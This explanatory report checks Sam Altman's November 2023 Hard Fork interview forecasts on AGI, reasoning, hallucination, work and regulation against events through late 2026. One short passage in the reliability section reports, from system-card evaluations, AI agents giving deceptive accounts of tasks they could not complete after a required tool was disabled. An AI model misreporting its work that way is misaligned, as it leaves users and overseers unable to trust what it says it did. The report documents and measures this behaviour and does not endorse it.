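# What Sam Altman predicted on Hard Fork in November 2023, and what happened

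## What was the interview, and what could AI do at the time?

On 15 November 2023 the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for Hard Fork, the weekly podcast they host for The New York Times. OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The conversation lasted about 54 minutes and covered how fast AI would improve, what it would do to people's work, how governments should regulate it, whether companies should let anyone download their models, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's founders had set out to build. OpenAI's board fired Altman two days after the interview.

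AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. There is no more exact definition that people agree on. In the interview, Altman called the term meaningless, although it appears in OpenAI's mission statement.

### The week of the interview

Newton recounts in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that he and Altman ran into each other a few days before OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, and that Altman suggested they talk about AI's long-term future. Altman therefore chose the subject and had more than a week to think about it, so it is fairer to hold him to his answers than to offhand remarks.

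On Friday 17 November, the board removed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity. By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had also hired Altman to lead a new research group. By Monday afternoon, according to Platformer, more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman and Brockman came back.

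The Hard Fork episode, The New York Times' *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), came out in the middle of this, on Monday 20 November. It ran 94 minutes because the hosts put a recap of the weekend before the interview. The programme notes introduced Altman as OpenAI's former chief executive, but late on Tuesday 21 November, in a statement that the Star Herald carried, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for him to return. He would do so under a new board made up of Bret Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on from the group that had fired him. The Daily, the Times's main news podcast, rebroadcast the interview later that week.

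### What AI could do in November 2023

The interview took place two weeks before the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. OpenAI's best released model was GPT-4, from March 2023. Users could talk to ChatGPT aloud as well as type. The mayor of San Francisco, London Breed, said that week that it had 100 million users. OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted it, so the day before the interview it had stopped taking new sign-ups for the paid version.

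GPT-4 was useful for short pieces of work that a person could check. Its best-known fault was hallucination, or stating false things as fact. Earlier that year, lawyers in New York had filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. GPT-4 could also do very little on its own. An agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf over many steps, such as planning a trip and then booking it, and in late 2023 agents were mostly still to be built. The closest product OpenAI had on sale was GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could customise with their own instructions and documents. OpenAI had announced them at its developer conference nine days before the interview, and Platformer described them as a first step toward agents.

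Politicians had only recently begun to act on AI. President Biden had signed an executive order about two weeks before the interview, and Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, which Altman attended, at the start of November.

### The outlook behind his answers

Most of what Altman told Roose and Newton makes more sense in light of a policy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases a series of gradually stronger models so that society can adapt step by step. The reasoning is roughly that if a laboratory worked in secret for ten years and then released something vastly capable, schools, courts and legislatures would have no experience with anything like it. If the laboratory releases a weak model first, the model's mistakes do less damage, users find faults that the company's own testers missed, and lawmakers have something concrete to argue about.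 The public can then learn from each model before the next one arrives. In the interview, Altman spoke of society and the technology "coevolving", which implies influence in both directions, since what people do with one model also affects how the company builds the next.

This only works if each step is small enough for institutions to keep up, but no single company controls the size of the steps. Releases also provoke rivals. Platformer, citing a report in The Atlantic, wrote that OpenAI launched ChatGPT less because it was confident the product would benefit society than because it feared that Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, was about to launch its own chatbot. If that is right, competition influenced the timing of OpenAI's most consequential release more than any thought about what the public was ready for.

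In the interview Altman placed himself between two camps that argued for much of 2023. Accelerationists held, almost without reservation, that faster progress in AI was good. The cautious camp wanted laboratories to slow down or stop, and some of its members had signed an open letter in March asking for a six-month pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4. Iterative deployment, the policy of releasing models one after another, suits someone in the middle because it gives accelerationists new releases and gives the cautious camp warning time. A sceptic in either camp could reply that a company selling subscriptions would have released its models this way anyway.

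The next day Altman took the same step-by-step approach to regulation at a summit of chief executives held alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in San Francisco. (O'Brien (2023), for the Associated Press, and Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, put his appearance on Thursday 16 November, while Bloomberg's *Altman Says ‘Heavy Regulation’ on AI Not Needed Yet, But Will Be* (2023) puts it on Wednesday.) He said that current models did not need heavy regulation and that the next couple of generations probably would not either. He said some collective global supervision might make sense once a model could match the output of a whole company, then of a country, then of the world. He gave no years, but OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, so at that pace a couple of generations would have lasted until the late 2020s.

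Altman was aware of how his call for regulation sounded. In a fuller set of quotations from O'Sullivan, Altman called open-source AI "awesome" and worried that rules for the strongest models could turn into regulatory capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He did not want to tell governments to ignore present harms or to go after small companies. He asked them to trust that the technology would become powerful and frightening and to regulate it then, which he called a "very difficult needle to thread".

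Altman also said on the panel that current AI tools were "not that powerful", according to Mollman, but that people could tell the improvement would continue, even if humans are poor at picturing exponential growth. He predicted that AI would be "the greatest leap forward of any of the big technological revolutions", according to the Associated Press text printed in Industrial Distribution's *Corporate, Global Leaders Peer into a Future Expected to Be Reshaped*. Bloomberg reported that, on elections, he was less worried about fake images and videos, which people already understood, than about new methods such as persuasion tailored to each voter. When he said that humanity was "on a path to self-destruction", he was arguing that the species needs new technology, including AI, to get off that path.

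### Does the interview help explain the firing?

Roose and Newton suggested to their listeners that the interview at least partly explained Altman's firing, because it showed the outlook that had made him controversial inside OpenAI. He recorded it before the board fired him, so it contains nothing about the firing. Their suggestion depends on whether the board turned against him because of a dispute over that outlook.

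There was certainly a dispute inside OpenAI over how fast to move. The day after Altman was fired, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who removed him, told staff that the firing was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer, some employees took him to mean that Altman was moving too fast, and the release of GPTs had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought The Atlantic's reporting strongly supported the theory that the firing grew out of a conflict between releasing products quickly and doing research cautiously. If that theory is right, Altman's Hard Fork interview gives one side of the dispute that led to his firing.

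The directors gave a different reason. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after a review, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement contains no complaint about any product or forecast. Two executives then said safety was not the cause. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the cause was a breakdown in communication, and Shear wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. Neither man had taken part in the decision, so their statements are weaker evidence than those of someone who had.

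Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was one of the four directors who fired Altman. In May 2024 she gave her first long account of the firing on a podcast, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She also said he had lied to other directors to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She disputed the popular idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors. That idea had spread within days of the firing, when news reports described an internal project called Q* that could reportedly do grade-school mathematics.

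Her most quoted example, that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, is weaker than it sounds. Developers had been able to use a closely related model for months, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the chatbot to take off, so Altman may have thought the launch too minor to report. The claim about the campaign to remove her is more serious, but she produced no documents to support it.

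More evidence came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial and the people involved had to testify. Toner said in video testimony that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" and that there was no single cause, according to Newsday. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman conceded that there had been misunderstandings, but ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." In March 2024, a law firm that the new board hired had found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether he had misled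 anyone.

Sutskever's timeline is the strongest evidence against the hosts' suggestion. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reports that he had been considering his concerns for about a year before the firing, since around the launch of ChatGPT and long before GPTs. Disagreement about pace probably made the mistrust worse. The board had to judge whether OpenAI was being careful enough, and directors can't do that if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, whatever they think of his views. Altman's views were no secret in November 2023, as he had been explaining them to governments all year. But the charge concerned what he told his directors in private, which nobody can assess from a podcast.

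### How to check what he said

The interview is a better guide to what Altman expected, or wanted people to think he expected. Checking it against later events takes some care because he did several different things in an hour.

Some of his statements were forecasts, but hardly any had a date. The only years he mentioned were 2026, 2028 and 2030, for when people would stop discussing AI's unreliability. An undated forecast is hard to prove wrong, because a defender can always say that it hasn't happened yet, so a plain count of hits and misses will flatter him. It helps to ask how quickly each prediction came true, and whether a well-informed person in November 2023 would have bet against it. He deserves little credit for correctly predicting that models would get better, since almost everyone in the field expected that.

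He also described what a system would have to do before he would call it AGI. This is a condition, not a prediction, so the questions are whether any system has since met it and whether Altman has kept to it or moved to another. A system could meet his condition without persuading anyone else that AGI had arrived.

Altman also made statements of intent about what OpenAI would do or what he wanted governments to do. This report compares them with what the company later did and what he later asked of lawmakers. A change of course does not show that he was insincere in 2023, because circumstances changed too, so the assessment includes any reasons he gave for the change.

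Altman ran the company whose products would help determine whether many of his forecasts came true, and he was raising money for it at the time, which gave him a reason to sound confident. His exact words matter for that reason, but the transcripts in circulation began as speech-recognition output and contain errors. Where the wording is in doubt, the recording is more reliable.

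## When did Altman say AGI would arrive, and has his own test for it been met?

Altman gave Roose and Newton a timeframe in years for reliability but no date for AGI. He called AGI "a ridiculous and meaningless term", said the rate of progress was what mattered, and did not expect the world to agree on when AGI had arrived. But he did give a condition for calling a system AGI, and it is specific enough to check.

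### Google DeepMind's levels

To get around the problem of defining AGI, the hosts brought up *Levels of AGI*, a paper that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published earlier that month. It replaces the yes-or-no question with levels based on how well a system performs compared with people and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A general system at level one, "emerging", does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. At level two, "competent", it matches at least the median skilled adult on most tasks. Levels three and four require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and at level five the system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level one, and Altman accepted that rating.

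That committed him to very little, since few people in 2023 doubted that ChatGPT could match an unskilled person at a broad set of written tasks. The ladder also measures something different from what he went on to describe. It compares systems with people mostly on work people already do, so a system could rank high on it without discovering anything.

In July 2024 OpenAI introduced its own scale of AI capability, which rises from chatbots through reasoners, agents and "innovators" that help with inventions to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Google DeepMind's scale has no equivalent of that top level, and asked where superintelligence would fit on OpenAI's. The innovator level is the closest to what Altman had described on Hard Fork.

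### Better reasoning and new ideas

In the interview he said that models would have to reason better, and that OpenAI would need new research ideas because making GPT-4 bigger would not be enough. He also wanted a system to be able to discover "novel physics". In an analogy he credited to Sutskever, Isaac Newton could have studied every textbook of his day and still not have invented calculus, which was a separate phase of his work. Language models had done the studying but nothing like inventing calculus.

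Reasoning improved within a year. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly on next-word prediction, then adjusted it to give answers people preferred. In September 2024 the company released o1, the first of what the industry now calls reasoning models, which go through a further kind of training. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a competition maths question or a program that must pass tests. The model writes a long series of intermediate steps and then answers. The training software adjusts the model to make similar steps more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. After enough rounds of this, models start to check their results, notice mistakes and try another approach, without anyone having shown them how.

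OpenAI did not publish the details, but the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025. For each problem, DeepSeek's software drew a group of answers from the model and scored them. It calculated how many standard deviations each score was above or below the group's average, then made the above-average answers more likely. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on these rewards alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16 to 71 percent while the model stayed the same size.

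So the gain came from a new way of training rather than a bigger model, which is a good reason to say that the field found an idea beyond scale. OpenAI itself reported a similar gain, from 12 percent on the AIME for GPT-4o, its best ordinary model at the time, to 74 percent for o1. A sceptic can answer that the ingredients were old. DeepMind had used training by reward to build AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat a world champion in 2016, and by 2022 researchers knew that language models did better when they wrote out their steps. Scale also soon mattered again, because o1's results kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for the reward training and gave the model longer to work on each problem. Still, most new methods combine old parts, and no company was selling a general model that worked this way in November 2023.

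When Altman told the hosts that progress needed better reasoning and new ideas, he was probably describing work already under way at OpenAI. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the company's reasoning project had once been called Q*, the name that appeared in news reports after his firing. That makes his remark less impressive as a forecast.

### The gluon result

Whether AI has met the demand for novel physics is much harder to settle. The best case to examine is from February 2026 and concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.

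Physicists compute a quantity called an amplitude to work out how likely gluons are to interact in a particular way. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, called negative and positive helicity. Standard textbook arguments give an amplitude of zero when one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity, at "tree level", the approximation that leaves out quantum loops. Physicists had therefore largely set that case aside, as OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains.

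The textbook argument that the amplitude vanishes when only one gluon is negative is mostly counting. For n gluons, every term in the amplitude multiplies together n vectors that describe the gluons' spins and at most n − 2 momenta. There are too few momenta to pair with all the spin vectors, so each term must contain at least one product of two spin vectors. The theory leaves some freedom in how to write those vectors, and when only one gluon is negative, physicists can write them so that every such product is zero, which makes every term zero. But writing them this way requires dividing by a quantity that measures how far each gluon is out of line with the negative one. In a special alignment called half-collinear, that quantity is zero, so the argument fails, and the amplitude does not vanish.

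Four academic physicists, one of whom also works for OpenAI, wrote the preprint with an OpenAI executive. The human authors worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions, because the complexity of the standard method grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, greatly simplified these expressions, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of GPT-5.2 then worked on the problem for roughly 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The authors checked the formula against the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building large amplitudes out of smaller ones, and against the soft theorem, which constrains what happens to an amplitude as one particle's energy goes to zero.

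OpenAI published comments from two physicists with the announcement. Nathaniel Craig, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the preprint "journal-level research advancing the frontiers of theoretical physics". Nima Arkani-Hamed, of the Institute for Advanced Study, was excited by the simple expressions, but said he had long felt that finding simple formulas "might be automatable by computers". OpenAI chose which comments to publish, so praise is to be expected. Arkani-Hamed praised a particular skill, recognising a simple pattern in a messy calculation, and hoped for a general tool that would do it.

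### The proofs of autumn 2026

Larger results followed in mathematics. In September, Friar (2026) reported in *The Work Now Within Reach* that one of OpenAI's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars.

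On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory of gluons alone, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on.

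Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

### Is any of this novel physics?

There is a decent case that the gluon formula counts as a discovery in physics. It is a new result in physics, and it corrected something specialists believed. Most theoretical physicists spend their careers deriving consequences from theories they already accept. Stephen Hawking did this in 1974 when he calculated that black holes give off radiation. No one has yet detected that radiation from a black hole, but hardly anyone would deny that Hawking made a discovery in physics. If the standard is a result that a good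 theorist would be pleased to publish, an AI system met it in February 2026, with people choosing the topic and working out the first cases.

But Altman probably meant more than that, judging by his analogy to Newton, who produced the concepts and laws that later physicists calculated with. None of the 2026 results is a new law of nature that an experiment has confirmed. The half-collinear alignment requires momenta with complex values or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. It cannot occur among real gluons in ordinary spacetime, so no particle collider can test the formula directly. The Yang–Mills proof gives a firm foundation to a theory that physicists have used for decades, but it does not change the theory's predictions.

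Being mathematics does not rule out the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, since calculus is mathematics too. But Newton's calculus gave people a new way to pose problems, whereas these results solve problems that people had posed long before. The AI proofs may contain methods that mathematicians will come to use as they use calculus, but it is too early to tell.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can invent a theory. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test is much stricter than Altman's. It is also hard to run fairly, because far less text survives from before 1911 than laboratories now use to train a model, so a system might fail for lack of training data. Still, the test separates inventing a theory from working within an existing one,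 and the 2026 results all involve work within existing theories.

There is also some direct evidence about originality. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Epoch studies trends in AI, so these results are weak evidence of how the same models would do in physics. But one would expect roughly this weakness from how developers train reasoning models, because training can reward a correct proof, which a computer can check, while no computer can reliably check whether a research idea is worth having.

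Altman's test has been met if "novel physics" includes new consequences of known theories, but not if it means physics of the kind Newton did. The second reading fits his analogy better. More recently, he has also placed at least some of the discovery in the future. In December 2026 he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be able to help discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

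### The dates he gave later

Altman had refused to talk about timing, but in January 2025 he wrote on his blog, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", and added that he meant AGI as OpenAI had traditionally understood it. That qualification changes the test, because OpenAI had in the past described AGI as a "system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as Futurism noted. This is a standard of usefulness and doesn't require any discoveries. OpenAI was promoting its new reasoning models at the time, and Fortune (2025) described rumours that it had already made the breakthrough in secret. The rumours grew after the writer Gwern Branwen argued that reasoning models could produce the data needed to train stronger successors.

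That September, he gave a year for something closer to his 2023 test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes him as saying that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for more than 160 years, so the proof found with Claude arguably fulfils this prediction about four years early, although a mathematician guided the approach.

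Altman changed his position several times over the following winter. In December 2025 he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and conceded that the field had never defined it, according to Windows Central. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". He withdrew this a few days later. *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*, published by techyes, quotes him as saying that he had meant it "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably no big one. Later in February, in New Delhi, he said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

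The correction to Forbes is the most informative of these statements, because Altman made it after someone had taken his words literally. It is also fairly consistent with what he told Hard Fork. In 2026 he still thought AGI required new ideas, but he now expected several moderate ones to be enough.

In August 2026, Altman gave a date. Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders for TIME in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, and other outlets picked up a remark of Altman's, which they reported with different degrees of confidence. The Ukrainian newspaper ZN.ua, in *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, reported that he said OpenAI may build an internal system at the level of AGI by the end of 2026. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reported that he estimated the company would declare AGI achieved internally by December. In either version, OpenAI would judge whether the system qualifies,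 and the public might not be able to use it.

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Reaching AGI had legal consequences under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's report that he now called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That seems right about the briefing at least, because Brockman got the benefit of the announcement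 without making a testable claim.

OpenAI has been more specific about a narrower goal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had aimed to have an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026, and Latent Space reported that in August he said Astra met that goal. Altman confirmed at the company's developer conference on 29 September that OpenAI had reached it, according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was again judging its own results, but it had named a capability and a month in advance, which Altman declined to do for AGI in 2023.

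In November a clip spread online that seemed to show Altman announcing AGI at a conference run by the news outlet Semafor. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, says the clip was taken out of context. The interviewer had asked whether OpenAI's AI could now improve itself. Altman answered that it was hard to draw a clear line, as with AGI, and that one could not say there had been no AGI before and now suddenly there was. Asked whether AI was designing its own successors without human supervision, he said "absolutely not".

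Altman's language about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control, has if anything become more cautious. In July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, on a podcast released on 6 December, he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". With just over three weeks of the year left, he had not announced the internal system he had talked about in August.

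## Were his forecasts about reliability, work and business right?

Altman was more definite about hallucination than about AGI. He told Roose and Newton that the next model would hallucinate "much less", and that by 2026, 2028 or 2030 "we just don't talk about this anymore". Some experts were less optimistic. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that hallucination was inherent in how language models produce text, one word after another.

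### Did models hallucinate less?

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. The cards show a large improvement, with setbacks along the way.

The worst setback came on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, and the smaller o4-mini three times as often (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI explained that small models know less about the world, and that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more things right as well as more things wrong. Accuracy did rise, from 47 percent for o1 to 59 percent for o3, but OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause of the hallucinations.

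GPT-5 reversed the trend that August. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave its models prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and had another language model with web access check the answers for factual errors. The share of claims containing an error was 65 percent lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, and 26 percent lower for its faster version than for GPT-4o, the 2024 successor to GPT-4. Human reviewers agreed with the grading model's verdicts only 75 percent of the time, but OpenAI looked into the disagreements and thought the model had usually caught errors that the people missed.

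Some of the improvement came from models declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, did not answer 1 percent of the questions and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5's small reasoning model did not answer 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, although it also answered slightly fewer correctly.

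The usual way of scoring tests encourages guessing. Suppose a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or a blank scores zero. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank. If a wrong answer scores minus one instead, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank only when *p* is above one half.

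Reliability slipped slightly again in late 2025, when GPT-5.1's reasoning version made more errors than GPT-5's, according to OpenAI system card figures reported by the website AIgazine. GPT-5.2 then did better than both. The largest recent drop in errors came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's hallucination rate on an internal benchmark at about a third of the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

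There are reasons to be cautious about that last figure. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that OpenAI first gave Astra's rate as 4.2 percent, cut it to 2 percent within hours, and then restored the original number. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. The benchmark may also measure false statements about the model's own capabilities rather than about the world. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and says elsewhere in the announcement that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is almost exactly the ratio between the two scores.

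An independent test also showed a big improvement. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models without web search on 6,000 questions across 42 subjects, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, measured a hallucination rate of 51 percent for Astra, against 92 percent for Sol. Astra also answered slightly more questions correctly, so the improvement did not come only from declining to answer more often.

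| Newer model | Test | Predecessor's rate | Newer model's rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | PersonQA | 16% (o1) | 33% | OpenAI |
| o4-mini | PersonQA | 16% (o1) | 48% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 Thinking | SimpleQA | 46% (o3) | 40% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Claims in ChatGPT-style answers | 1.1% (GPT-5) | 1.5% | AIgazine |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claims in ChatGPT-style answers | 1.5% (GPT-5.1) | 0.8% | AIgazine |
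| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal benchmark | 12.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4.2% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience | 92% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 51% | Artificial Analysis |

Each row compares two models on one test. Rates from different rows should not be compared, because the tests vary in difficulty, some allow web searches, and they divide by different totals. Astra, for example, is not sixty times less reliable than GPT-5.2. SimpleQA counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, while Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that its rate counts them as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its rate is 20 percent by the first method and 50 percent by the second.

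Even scores from the same test can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI reported a SimpleQA rate of 51 percent for o3 in April 2025 and 46 percent in August, and it warns that comparison figures come from the latest version of each model. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test, so Astra's September score isn't comparable with newer ones. On the revised test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68 percent. Models can now be very good at declining to answer when they don't know, but they still have large gaps in their knowledge.

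Agents can also misreport the work they do. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool that a task required, o3 gave a deceptive answer 61 percent of the time and GPT-5's reasoning version 11 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test with a missing search tool, in which Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

Altman was right that "the next model" would hallucinate much less, if he meant GPT-5. The setback with o3 shows that better reasoning did not guarantee fewer hallucinations.

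### Have people stopped talking about it?

Hallucinations have not stopped in 2026, the earliest of his three years. Courts were still dealing with the same problem as in the New York lawyers' case in 2023. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases worldwide in which someone had submitted content invented by AI. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey now gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

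OpenAI itself uses reliability as a selling point. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that, according to the company, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Advertising this improvement suggests that doctors, lawyers and banks still worry about hallucinations.

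Falling error rates have not stopped people from discussing AI's mistakes, partly because people now give AI longer jobs. GPT-5.2 gets 0.8 percent of claims wrong, counting minor errors. If errors occur independently, a report with 100 claims has a 55 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55). Someone still has to check the report, and checking takes more work when mistakes are rare and look like the correct claims around them. Altman's own deadline is 2030, but people will stop discussing the problem only if models can find their own mistakes or the remaining ones are harmless.

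### Did the economy have as much inertia as he said?

Altman's broadest economic forecast was that AGI would matter "less than we think", because society has inertia and people adapt. He made the same argument in December 2024 at The New York Times's DealBook Summit, where he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less".

In August 2026 he recalled a different expectation, telling the podcaster David Senra that he had thought disruption would come very quickly after GPT-4, with the "software business up for grabs right away", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. He said he had been wrong about the speed because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He compared them to customers who kept visiting Blockbuster, the video rental chain, after Netflix began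 mailing DVDs. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he was glad that this would make the transition "smoother and slower", but concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

This is hard to reconcile with what he said on Hard Fork. GPT-4 was only eight months old then, so if he expected rapid disruption, he should have been expecting it at the time of the interview. Instead, he talked about inertia. Perhaps he thought that software companies would lose their customers immediately while most of society carried on as before. He may also have misremembered, or been more reassuring in public than in private. The forecast he gave Roose and Newton has proved more accurate than the one he now remembers making.

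Inertia is also a convenient explanation for a company that sells AI, because it makes customers responsible for the delay. Jez Corden, Windows Central's executive editor, thinks most people don't find AI very useful. When he asked Microsoft's Copilot for links to some of his old articles, it made them up. Altman gave Senra another explanation that is less flattering to OpenAI. He said the technology had not had its "iPhone moment", a product that changes how people use computers, and called this "mostly a product failure". He admitted that he still worked through his inbox by hand, although he had Codex, OpenAI's agent, to do it.

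Programming offers a partial test of these explanations. Programmers took up AI faster than most professions, and they can run a program to see whether it works, which makes a model's mistakes easy to catch. This suggests that unreliability, and not only habit, has held back adoption elsewhere. But programmers also like trying new tools more than most people do, which may explain part of the difference.

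The forecast was about the world after AGI, so strictly speaking, nobody can score it yet. Anyone who agrees with Greg Brockman that OpenAI has already reached AGI should count the forecast as a success so far. For everyone else, the slow spread of weaker systems is only suggestive evidence, because a system that could do a whole job unaided would give employers a much stronger reason to change.

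### What happened to jobs?

On Hard Fork, Altman advised people to master the newest tools, doubted that learning to code was good preparation for the future, and expected people to stay busy in new kinds of work. In May 2026 he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he had expected many more white-collar jobs to disappear by then. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he said, according to *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026).

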